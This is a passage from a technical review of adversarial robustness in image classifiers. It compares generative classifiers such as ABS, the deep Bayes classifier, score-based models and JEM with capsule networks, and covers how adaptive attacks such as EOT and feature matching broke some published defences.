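ABS's 80% accuracy under L2 attack is fairly credible. Its accuracy was 83% under the boundary attack alone, 83% under the best attack with estimated gradients, and 85% under latent descent. These methods work in very different ways, so their similar results make it less likely that they all missed an easy attack. The median perturbation needed to fool ABS was 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network and 1.1 for the plain one. Many of the altered digits also looked ambiguous to people, as if halfway between the old label and the new one.

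Still, 2.3 is well above the mean guarantee of 0.69, and a better attack might find adversarial examples between the two. Schott and colleagues tested their own defence, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke a related autoencoder classifier with an attack tailored to it.

The figures for binarised ABS are less reliable. Under L2 attack, latent descent left its accuracy at 97%, and only one attack, which used estimated gradients, brought it below 60%. Without that attack, the model would have looked far stronger. The L-infinity tests used only transfer attacks and attacks with estimated or approximate gradients. Rounding makes gradients hard to estimate, and no attack that uses only the predicted label was run to check the 77% figure.

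### Why ABS resists one attack and not the other

ABS keeps 80% of its accuracy under the L2 limit but 8% under the per-pixel limit, mainly because the per-pixel limit allows a much larger total change. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is more than five times the L2 limit in the table and more than three times the change that typically fools ABS. There is no reason to expect a classifier that compares Euclidean distances to withstand a change that large.

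The adversarially trained network survives by a simple trick. Tramèr and Boneh examined the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained and found only three filters with substantial weight in its first layer. Each one acts as a threshold, with an output of the form

max(0, α(x − 0.3))

or the same with 0.7 in place of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, and brightening them by up to 0.3 does not activate these filters at all. Binarisation does much the same with a threshold of 0.5, which is why it lifts even the plain network from 0% to 64%. The protection depends closely on the size of the attack. Schott and colleagues note that with a limit of 0.35 instead of 0.3, binarised ABS would have been well ahead of the adversarially trained network.

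Binarising the input makes L2 attacks easier. An attacker only has to raise a black pixel just past 0.5, half the change needed to turn it white, and the autoencoders receive a white pixel after rounding. An L2 perturbation of 1.5 can flip nine black pixels this way, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, and the rounded image then differs from the original by an L2 distance of 3. This probably explains much of the drop from 80% to 39% when ABS binarises its input.

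Thresholds also cause gradient masking, because slightly increasing a black pixel doesn't affect the filters. The adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy under the L2 version of PGD but only 37% under the boundary attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 perturbation of more than 5 for this network, and the boundary attack reduced that to 1.4.

The nearest-neighbour model uses no neural network and no training against attacks, yet at L2 size 1.5 it scores 53%, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network. Much of ABS's robustness may therefore come from comparing images by Euclidean distance, which happens to suit both centred digits and attacks limited by Euclidean distance. The autoencoders add considerably to both accuracy and robustness.

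### Training against several attacks at once

An adversarially trained network resists the attacks it was trained on, so the natural alternative to ABS is to train on more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh did this on MNIST with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 10, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. For each training image, they generated one adversarial example of each type. Their "average" strategy trains the network on all three examples, and their "worst" strategy trains it only on the one with the highest loss. The last column of the table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each model classified correctly under every attack.

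| Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, worst | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training on a single type of attack gives almost no protection against the combination. Training on all three raises accuracy against the combination to about half, but somewhat lowers accuracy against each type separately. This is partly due to gradient masking. The networks again learned thresholds to resist L-infinity changes, and these hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks needed during training, so the networks learned to resist only weak versions of those attacks. For the "worst" strategy, accuracy under L2 attack was 75.7% when measured with PGD and 56.0% with all attacks together.

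*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improves adversarial training with a better attack, called multi steepest descent. At each step, the attack tries one move of each of three types from the current image, projects each result back within its limit, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The type of move can therefore change from step to step, which isn't possible when three separate attacks are run and their results compared.

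With the same three limits, their MNIST network reached 58.4% against the combination of attacks. They measured at most 42.1% for ABS and for the simpler training strategies. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for one of those strategies, so the exact figures depend on how each group trained and attacked its networks.

In the results reported for ABS, no single version resists both L-infinity and L2 attacks. Plain ABS keeps 8% accuracy under L-infinity attack, so it cannot keep more than that when the attacker may also choose other attacks. Binarised ABS cannot exceed 39%, even with the smaller L2 limit of 1.5.

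ABS still has one advantage despite these results. It was not trained on any attack, yet it classifies 78% of digits correctly when an attacker may change 12 pixels, where the network trained for L-infinity fails completely. Even a network trained against several attacks may fail when an attacker combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L-infinity noise and against small rotations and shifts, it resisted both attacks on 83.8% of digits. Combining weaker versions of the two attacks reduced this to 62.6%.

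### Beyond digits

ABS works poorly on photographs. In a preliminary experiment by Schott and colleagues, it classified 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any attack. By comparison, the adversarially trained network of Maini and colleagues classified 47.0% correctly while under attack in three norms, with limits of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. ABS also becomes slow when there are many classes, because it runs a separate search for each one.

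Ju and Wagner extended the model to more complex images under the name E-ABS. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, describes two obstacles to such an extension. One is that a powerful decoder can generate images outside its own class. If the decoder for 3s can also generate a passable 8, it will give a real 8 a high score. The bound's distance d to the nearest rival then shrinks towards r, and the guarantee disappears. A weaker decoder avoids this problem but cannot reproduce complicated images. The thesis reports a remedy that, together with other changes, extended robust generative classification from simple digits to structured colour images.

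The other obstacle is the measure of similarity. Suppose a photograph shows a striped cat and a decoder draws the same cat two pixels to the left. Many of the drawn stripes fall on gaps between the photographed ones, so the pixel distance is large, and a blurred brown patch might score better. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the choice of measure proved critical, and a different one improved the thesis's generative classifiers considerably. However, the bound for ABS holds because its score uses the same Euclidean distance as the attacker's budget, so a new measure needs a new argument for the bound.

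*Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (2023) keeps a discriminative network and uses analysis by synthesis only to direct the network's attention towards the relevant object. The network is a vision transformer, a standard type of image network. This method raised the accuracy of one small transformer from 78.1% to 79.5% on ImageNet, and from 13.9% to 18.7% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. But a version with feedback connections and no analysis by synthesis reached 79.1% and 18.2%, so most of the gain came from the feedback. None of these tests measured robustness to attacks.

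### Comparing models with people

All the robust accuracies above come from attacks within a fixed distance of a real image. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, removed this limit and used people's judgments as the standard. They searched for images on which two models confidently disagree, so that at least one model must be wrong about each image.

To make an image that model A labels "7" and model B labels "3", they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. Suppose A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.02, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.90 and 7 a probability of 0.20. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.80, so the image scores 0.80, above the required minimum of 0.75.

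In their MNIST experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine models: ABS, a much simpler generative model that measures how close an image is to the training examples of each digit, and seven others, including plain and adversarially trained networks. They chose 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give several digits a high rating or rule out all ten. The researchers then calculated how closely each model's probabilities correlated with each person's ratings.

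When both models in a pair were discriminative, the result was usually a meaningless pattern in which each model detected a different digit. When ABS was paired with a discriminative model, people almost always saw a real digit, the same one ABS detected. Across all 820 images, ABS predicted human ratings best, followed by the simpler generative model.

Golan and colleagues also tested alternative explanations for ABS's lead. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. Features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs did not match ABS, and ABS kept its lead when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

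Every model, including ABS, still predicted people's ratings less well than the average of the other participants' ratings did. ABS also did worse than the discriminative models on the 100 ordinary digits, so its advantage came from the strange images, which made up most of the test.

A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, required a replacement for ABS. It used JEM, a single network that learns both to label images and to give real images a high likelihood. At test time, JEM also makes 20 small adjustments to its input to raise that likelihood. The experiment compared seven models in two rounds, each with 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs, and sixty people rated the images. JEM predicted their ratings best overall, well ahead of a network with the same architecture but no generative training. That network also lacked the 20 adjustments, so the comparison does not separate their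 effect from that of generative training.

On the controversial images alone, JEM was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet. The simple generative model, which had come second on digits, came last, which fits the suspicion that comparing pixels works well mainly on MNIST. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos later found that far larger generative classifiers, made from text-to-image models, matched people's pattern of errors on photographs better than any earlier model.

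## How attackers adapt to generative classifiers

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) gave a qualified yes. Their best model is the relative of ABS that Tramèr and colleagues broke a year later, making it misclassify almost every image.

### The deep Bayes classifier

Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifier uses variational autoencoders, as ABS does. Instead of running ABS's long search for settings of the latent variables, it draws only ten from the encoder. This makes it much faster but exposes the encoder to attack, which ABS avoids.

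They compared seven ways of relating the image x, the label y and the latent variables z. The most robust in most of their tests, GBZ, assumes

p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z),

so the latent variables give rise to both the image and its label. One decoder turns z into an image and a second turns z into label probabilities. To score a label, the model shows the encoder the image together with that label, draws ten values of z from the distribution q that the encoder proposes, and computes for each

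score = log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y).

The first term measures how closely the decoded image matches x, and the second measures how strongly z indicates the label. The last two account for how typical z is and how likely the encoder was to produce it. The model undoes the logarithm, averages the ten results, and compares the labels using Bayes' rule.

Three detectors can reject an image. The marginal detector rejects it if p(x) is too low, and the logit detector rejects it if p(x, y) is too low for the predicted label. The KL detector uses only the output probabilities. If the model assigns "7" an average probability of 98% on training images of 7s, an image that gets 60% is suspicious. Li and colleagues set each threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of the training images.

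On CIFAR-10, two of their fully generative models classified fewer than half of the photographs correctly. They therefore tested fully generative models on only two classes, planes and frogs. In a separate experiment, they kept all ten classes and placed the generative model behind VGG16, a discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy. The generative part modelled features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer, written Φ(x), instead of the pixels. Distances between such features match human judgments of similarity better than pixel distances do.

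The table shows the percentage of images that GBZ classified correctly under two L-infinity attacks, PGD and a variant with momentum. The comparison network is VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and a network with random dropout elsewhere.

| Data | Limit | Comparison, PGD | GBZ, PGD | GBZ, momentum | Successful momentum attacks caught by KL detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 12.0 | 57.4 | 27.4 | 91.4 |
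| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 5.6 | 91.9 |
| Planes and frogs | 0.05 | 19.7 | 83.9 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG features | 0.02 | 0.6 | 38.3 | 43.5 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG features | 0.05 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 97.5 |

GBZ did far better than the comparison networks. But at the usual MNIST perturbation limit of 0.3, the momentum attack fooled it on most images, so the defence depended on the detectors at that limit.

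Li and colleagues took more care than many defenders. To check for gradient masking, they tried black-box attacks, which did worse than PGD. One that estimated gradients from the model's outputs left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, compared with 29.7% under PGD on the same comparison. They also designed an attack on the classifier and detector together, which minimised

log p(y|x + δ) + λ · max(0, detector's statistic − threshold),

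where y is the right label and λ sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. On MNIST with a limit of 0.2, ignoring the logit detector (λ = 0) brought accuracy down to 35.5%, but the detector caught 90.7% of the successes. With λ = 1 it caught only 22.4%, but accuracy rose to 71.2%. They concluded that the attacker could not beat both parts at once. Multiplying the figures out, the second setting still produced an undetected error on about 22% of images (0.288 × 0.776), compared with 6% for the first.

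They did not claim robustness to every attack. They warned that, for the version with VGG features, an attacker with full knowledge might find a small change to an image that moves its features close to those of the wrong class, and the model later failed in this way.

### Attacking a random score

Tramèr and colleagues focused on GBZ with the KL detector, under L-infinity limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They noticed a warning sign in the published results, where PGD left GBZ with 11.6% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can reduce any classifier to guessing by turning every image into the same mid-grey square, and an attack that tailors its changes to each image should bring accuracy to zero. PGD's settings may partly explain the result, since 40 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.4.

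Trying thousands of random perturbations pushed accuracy on MNIST below 50%, whereas adding more PGD steps or random draws did not help. The perturbations mattered little, because the score varies so much from one set of ten draws to the next that the model misclassifies an unaltered test digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker can therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the model misclassifies it. With a 5% chance of error each time, fourteen attempts give a better than even chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). Averaging over more draws would fix this but would make the classifier slower.

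A more serious attack needs an image that the model gets wrong whatever it happens to draw. The standard tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. A gradient computed from one run of a random model mostly reflects the luck of that run, so EOT averages the gradients from n runs:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(fᵢ(x), y),

where fᵢ is the model with its i-th set of random draws. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same idea by raising the number of draws from 10 to 100 while they computed the attack. They then tested the images on the original model with 10.

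Averaging does not help an attack that optimizes the wrong objective. The attackers compared the four terms of the score across labels and found that only log p(y|z) differed much between the right label and the others. They therefore dropped the other three terms and used ordinary PGD to minimize log p(y|z) for the right label. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The formula for GBZ suggests why one term mattered so much. The image decoder receives z but not the label, so the label can affect the quality of the reconstruction only through the encoder's choice of z. In practice, GBZ therefore classified mainly with its second decoder, a discriminative network that maps z to a label, even though the full model is formally generative.

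### Matching the features of another image

The attack on the label term was not designed to evade the KL detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. It had caught over 90% in most of the original tests on these datasets. Standard attacks tend to leave traces that a detector can pick up. PGD keeps raising the loss and ends with abnormally high confidence in the wrong label, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where confidence is abnormally low. Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern when they studied a different defence. Its detector relied on the pattern and failed completely against an attack that avoided both extremes.

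To evade the remaining detections, they first tried to minimise the KL detector's statistic directly, which was slow and did not work. Then they used feature matching. The attacker picks an unaltered image xₜ from another class and searches within the permitted distance of the original for an image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(xₜ)‖²,

where h is some internal quantity of the model. With the label decoder's output as h, the attack beat the CIFAR-10 classifier and detector together on 99% of images. With the VGG features Φ as h, it succeeded on all of them, and it no longer had to deal with the autoencoder, the four terms or the random draws.

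Suppose the original shows a ship and xₜ shows a truck. Everything after VGG16 receives only its features. If the altered ship has the same features as the truck, the encoder proposes the same latent variables for both, the scores have the same distribution, and any detector that uses these quantities treats the altered ship as a truck. In practice, a close match is enough. The attack is possible because VGG16 is an ordinary discriminative network, so tiny changes to the pixels can change its features a lot.

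A generative model built on discriminative features therefore inherits their weakness. It estimates p(Φ(x)|y), and even a perfect estimate would not help if an attacker can give an image of a ship the features of a truck. The same concern applies to the part model of Kortylewski and colleagues. The problem should be less serious when the features come from an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier evidence that it is hard to give an image the features of another class in such a network, but much of the protection would then come from adversarial training.

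The MNIST model works directly on pixels, so there is no feature network to exploit. Each adversarial digit fooled the model and its detector on about 90% of runs. The other 10% may be due to the model's own randomness, which also causes errors on clean digits. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, which did not change the model's accuracy, their attack succeeded on every image. The attack again used PGD on the label term, but it stopped as soon as an image also got past the detector.

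### Other tools, and signs of a weak test

Some classifiers contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to compute the output but substitutes a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can be a function that leaves the pixel unchanged. Because a rounded value is close to the original, the resulting gradient is inexact but usually points in a useful direction. The same substitute often works for defences that first remove noise from the image.

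Decision-based attacks, such as the boundary attack, use only the final label. Tramèr and colleagues note that these attacks can match gradient attacks if they run long enough, whereas transfer attacks are often weak because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside. One network they examined was designed to have useless gradients by making its units switch on and off abruptly in response to tiny input changes. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. An attack that estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations reduced that to 0.16%.

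Several of their warning signs apply to the tests of GBZ. Testing many attacks adds little evidence of robustness if the attacks are similar, and the three L-infinity attacks in the main tests were a single gradient step, PGD and PGD with momentum. Similar attacks should also give similar results, but on MNIST at 0.3, PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy to 32.5% and the momentum version reduced it to 5.6%, which suggests that PGD had not converged. PGD ran for only 40 steps from one starting point, and restarting from other random points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

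The black-box check can expose a weak white-box attack only when the black-box attack is stronger, so it can't show that both are weak. The randomness in GBZ's score probably hampered both, particularly the attack that estimated gradients from small differences between outputs.

### Score-based, hybrid and energy-based classifiers

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to test three later generative classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images. None of the three represents objects by parts, so the results are evidence only about generative models, not compositional ones.

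| Model | No attack | L-infinity up to 8/255 | L2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HybViT | 95.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |

Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier did much better in the same comparison, with 35.9% accuracy under L-infinity attack before they added further protection.

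*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the model in the first row, had already reported 0% at both limits. A score-based model learns which small changes make a noisy image more probable. By following these changes along a smooth path between an image and pure noise, it can compute the image's likelihood. The 2021 model takes the label as an extra input, computes log p(x|y) for all ten labels and picks the label with the highest value. Its clean accuracy came within half a point of a comparable discriminative network's, and it needed 3.11 bits per value, fewer than the flows that had traded likelihood for accuracy.

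Zimmermann and colleagues attacked the generative classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD). Computing the output and its gradient took about 90 minutes, so they used only 216 images, and they checked their gradients against numerical estimates. The model misclassified every attacked image. It had no clear advantage on corrupted images either. Its average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. But when noise corruptions, which resemble what the model saw in training, were excluded, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network scored 80.2%.

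HybViT is a vision transformer that Yang, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model*, trained on two tasks at once. Its loss is

classification loss + 100 × denoising loss,

and both tasks share the same features. At test time, however, it outputs p(y|x) directly and does not compare likelihoods. Yang and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the properties they analysed, but their main claims concern accuracy, image generation and stable training, and they say they did not aim to match the best models on every measure.

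Learning to denoise did not protect HybViT's discriminative output from attack. Chen and colleagues tried roughly the reverse, using the usual classification loss to train a diffusion network that classifies by its denoising errors. The network reached 82.5% test accuracy but had no robustness, and the images it generated looked like noise. The two results suggest that a model needs both generative training and a generative way of choosing the label to be robust. These are not sufficient, because the score-based classifier had both and still failed.

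JEM, which predicted people's judgments of controversial photographs best overall, stands for joint energy-based model. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the logits, the raw score f(x)[y] that an ordinary network gives each label before it converts the scores to probabilities. They reinterpret these as

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

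where Z is a constant that nobody can compute in practice. Dividing by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual label probabilities. Logits of 5 and 3 give 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 105 and 103. For an ordinary network the two cases are equivalent, but in JEM the second image is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the first.

JEM learns p(x) by raising it for real images and lowering it for images the model generates. It generates each image by starting from noise or an earlier sample and taking 20 noisy gradient steps towards higher p(x). This training resembles adversarial training, which also searches for inputs that strongly activate the network and then corrects its response to them. At test time, JEM adjusts its input with the same kind of steps towards higher p(x), which may undo an attack.

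Grathwohl and colleagues claimed "considerable robustness" for JEM. Their attacks included PGD with gradients through the adjustment steps, EOT, and two attacks that don't use gradients. JEM was more robust than an ordinary network even without the adjustment steps, and more robust still with them, but it was less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes. The team expected more steps to help, but lacked the resources to attack the model in that setting.

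Later versions of JEM were not much more robust. *JEM++* (2021) reports about the same robustness to PGD as JEM, still between that of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports somewhat more, from a version that trains more stably. The 8.2% that Chen and colleagues measured is compatible with the claim that JEM beats an undefended network, which usually scores about zero at this limit, but it is far below the adversarially trained network's 70.9%.

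### Which claims survived

Of the four models, only the deep Bayes classifier has had the central claim about it overturned, and only in part. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the other three generative arrangements, test L2 limits or try the marginal and logit detectors. Omitting the detectors hardly matters on CIFAR-10, because they would receive the same matched features. On MNIST they work from pixels, and in the original tests the marginal detector caught every successful momentum attack on GBZ at 0.3, but neither study tested it against the stronger attack.

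ABS also remains unbroken, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attacks on it and left that as an exercise for the reader. The weaknesses they exploited in GBZ do not apply directly to ABS, because it has a separate decoder for each digit, uses no label decoder or VGG features, and does not rely on its encoder at test time. Tramèr and colleagues also say that their attacks do not show that the underlying techniques are worthless, only that claims of robustness need to be tested with strong adaptive attacks. The failure of GBZ is therefore weak evidence against generative classification in general.

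The score-based classifier's failure is much harder to dismiss, because the classifier works on pixels, compares p(x|y) directly and has excellent likelihoods. Zimmermann and colleagues also ruled out wrongly ranked likelihoods for blended images as an explanation. Unlike the flow model of Fetaya and colleagues, the score-based model correctly gave blends of two photographs a lower likelihood than the photographs themselves, but this did not make it more robust.

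They suggest two reasons why robustness on MNIST might not carry over to photographs. The first, also raised about ABS, is that Euclidean distance suits digits better than photographs. The second is that robustness may require few latent variables. ABS has eight per digit, while the score-based model has as many as the image has pixel values. Li and colleagues had varied the number of latent variables on MNIST. Under PGD with a limit of 0.2, cutting it from 128 to 16 raised the accuracy of one generative arrangement from 35.1% to 49.7%, but GBZ showed no clear trend. Their PGD attack later proved too weak for GBZ, so the other arrangement's gain may also be partly due to a weak attack.

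## Capsule networks

None of the generative classifiers described so far represents an object by its parts. Capsule networks have parts and wholes built into their design, but they learn mainly to output the right label. If they handle attacks or unfamiliar views better than ordinary networks, the explanation should be this part-whole structure rather than the comparison of likelihoods that generative classifiers use.

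### Parts that vote for wholes

An ordinary unit in a network outputs one number, which roughly measures how strongly a feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced the best-known version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. In this version, the vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, slant or stroke thickness. For example, a capsule for a horizontal bar should output a long vector wherever one is present, and the vector should change direction as the bar tilts.

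Their network for MNIST digits has two levels of capsules. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the image into 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each, which are meant to represent small parts at different positions. Above them are ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each. Every primary capsule i casts a vote for every digit j by multiplying its output u by a learned matrix W:

û(j|i) = W(ij) u(i)

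A vote is a prediction of the whole's pose from the pose of one part. For example, the position and tilt of a nose imply a position and tilt for the face, and so do those of a mouth. If the two predictions agree, there is probably a face, but they won't agree if the mouth is above the nose.

This is also why capsules should cope with new viewpoints. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, write each pose as a 4 × 4 matrix M and each vote as MW. If the votes of two parts agree, then M₁W₁ = M₂W₂. A change of viewpoint multiplies both poses by the same matrix T, and TM₁W₁ = TM₂W₂, so the votes still agree. The matrices W, which describe how parts fit into the whole, do not have to change. But the argument only works if the network estimates the parts' poses correctly in the new view, and the first capsules take those poses from an ordinary convolutional layer,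 without any pose labels to learn from.

### Routing by agreement

A part normally belongs to only one whole, so the network has to decide which digit should receive its vote. Sabour and colleagues settle this with a short calculation for each image:

1. Set a score b(ij) to zero for every part i and digit j.
2. Convert each part's scores into weights that sum to 1 over the digits: c(ij) = exp(b(ij)) / Σₖ exp(b(ik)).
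3. Add up the weighted votes for each digit: s(j) = Σᵢ c(ij) û(j|i).
4. "Squash" the total, which keeps its direction but brings its length below 1: v(j) = ‖s(j)‖² / (1 + ‖s(j)‖²) × s(j)/‖s(j)‖.
5. Raise the score of each vote that points the same way as the result: b(ij) ← b(ij) + v(j) · û(j|i).
6. Return to step 2, for three rounds in all.

Suppose an image contains two strokes. Both of their votes for "7" are (2, 0), but their votes for "1" are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). In the first round all weights are 0.5. The total for "7" has length 2, which step 4 squashes to 0.8, while the votes for "1" cancel out to zero. Step 5 then adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score of each vote for "7", which raises the vote's weight to 0.83. By the third round the weight is 0.97 and the capsule for "7" has a length of 0.94.

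Hinton and colleagues replaced this procedure with EM routing, a form of clustering. It treats each higher capsule as a bell curve over votes and alternates between fitting each curve to the votes assigned to it and reassigning the votes to the curves that fit them best. A higher capsule becomes active if the votes assigned to it cluster tightly enough.

### What the training rewards

The main loss in the 2017 network concerns only the labels. For each digit k it is

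L(k) = T(k) max(0, 0.9 − ‖v(k)‖)² + 0.5 (1 − T(k)) max(0, ‖v(k)‖ − 0.1)²,

where T(k) is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 otherwise. It pushes the right capsule to a length of at least 0.9 and the others to 0.1 or less.

A second loss gives the network a generative element. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule, with the other nine capsules set to zero. Sabour and colleagues multiply the squared pixel errors by 0.0005 before adding them to the main loss, so that reconstruction doesn't dominate. This reconstruction loss encourages the capsule to record how the digit looks, and it lowered the error on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%. But the network labels an image by picking the longest digit capsule. Unlike ABS, it doesn't compare how well each of the ten digits would explain the image.

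Stacked capsule autoencoders, which Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues proposed in 2019, are generative in a much fuller sense. They first learn parts by rebuilding each image from small templates that they can move, turn and stretch, and then learn objects that predict the poses of those parts. They use labels only after this training. The attacks and ablations below concern discriminative capsule networks, so the results may not apply to these autoencoders.

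### The original claims

Sabour and colleagues tested a capsule network and a convolutional network on unfamiliar views using affNIST, a set of MNIST digits with small rotations, shears, stretches and shifts. The training data included only the shifts. Both networks scored 99.2% on ordinary digits, but on affNIST the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%.

Hinton and colleagues used smallNORB, a collection of photographs of toy animals, people, planes, trucks and cars. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on a narrow range of camera directions and tested both on the rest. They stopped training the capsule network once it matched the convolutional network's accuracy on familiar views, because a more accurate network would probably do better on new views as well.

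| Error on smallNORB | Convolutional | Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar directions | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| New directions | 20% | 13.5% |
| Familiar heights | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| New heights | 17.8% | 12.3% |

They also reported that the capsule network resisted two white-box attacks much better than the convolutional network did. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large gradient step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small ones. FGSM pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below chance, which is 20% for five classes, but the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%.

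But as in the tests of GBZ, accuracy that stops falling at chance suggests a weak attack. Hinton and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that the capsule network's gradients were about a hundred times smaller than the convolutional network's but contained fewer exact zeros, so numerical failure was not the whole explanation. When they computed the perturbations on a separate convolutional network, the capsule network did not do noticeably better than another convolutional network. The white-box advantage may therefore have come at least partly from the difficulty of attacking through the routing.

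### Removing the components one by one

The convolutional network that scored 66% on affNIST was a weak baseline. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, point out that it ended in fully connected layers, which learn separate weights for every position in the image. Most modern networks instead use global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions, so the feature's location matters little.

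They compared such a network with several versions of the capsule network. In the original version, each primary capsule has its own vote matrices, so what the network learns about a stroke in one place does not apply to the same stroke elsewhere. The "shared" versions use the same matrices at different positions. All the networks in the table scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on affNIST |
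|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected layers | 35.4 | 66% |
| Original capsule network | 13.5 | 79% |
| Capsules without routing | 13.5 | 81.8% |
| Capsules with shared matrices | 7.5 | 89.0% |
| Capsules with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 | 93.2% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.1% |

The two features most specific to capsules, routing and separate vote matrices, both made the network less robust to these changes. Without them, the capsule network is close to ordinary average pooling. Much of its original lead also came from its larger filters, which covered 9 × 9 pixels, compared with 5 × 5 in the convolutional network. When both networks used 5 × 5 filters, the capsule network led by only four points, and with 3 × 3 filters it fell behind.

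In a separate set of runs, Gu, Tresp and Hu took the version with shared matrices and no routing and changed its three remaining components in turn. The unchanged version scored 93.6% in these runs. Removing the squashing function cut accuracy to 80.4%. Removing the reconstruction loss made no difference, and replacing the capsule network's label loss with the standard one raised accuracy slightly, to 94.7%.

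Their criticism applies to the 2017 routing method. In the same comparison, they list accuracies of 93.1% for EM routing and 92.2% for a stacked capsule autoencoder, although the autoencoder was less accurate on ordinary digits.

On images of two overlapping digits, by contrast, routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%, and switching to shared matrices lowered it to 86.4%. Average pooling hurts accuracy on this task because it discards the positions that help to tell the two digits apart. But a convolutional network with fully connected layers and large filters beat capsules in a direct comparison, 97.1% to 95.2%. Gu, Tresp and Hu acknowledge that they found no single convolutional network that beats capsules at everything. They needed one design for distorted digits and another for overlapping ones.

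They also tested whether individual numbers in a capsule correspond to properties such as rotation or width, as the theory requires. They rotated, shifted or stretched a digit and measured how concentrated the resulting change was in a few numbers. The squashing function and the reconstruction loss made it much more concentrated, while routing made it less so. For rotation, the concentration score was 0.033 without routing and 0.003 with it.

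None of these experiments included adversarial attacks. Gu, Tresp and Hu excluded them because the contest between attacks and defences made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

### Attacks on capsule networks

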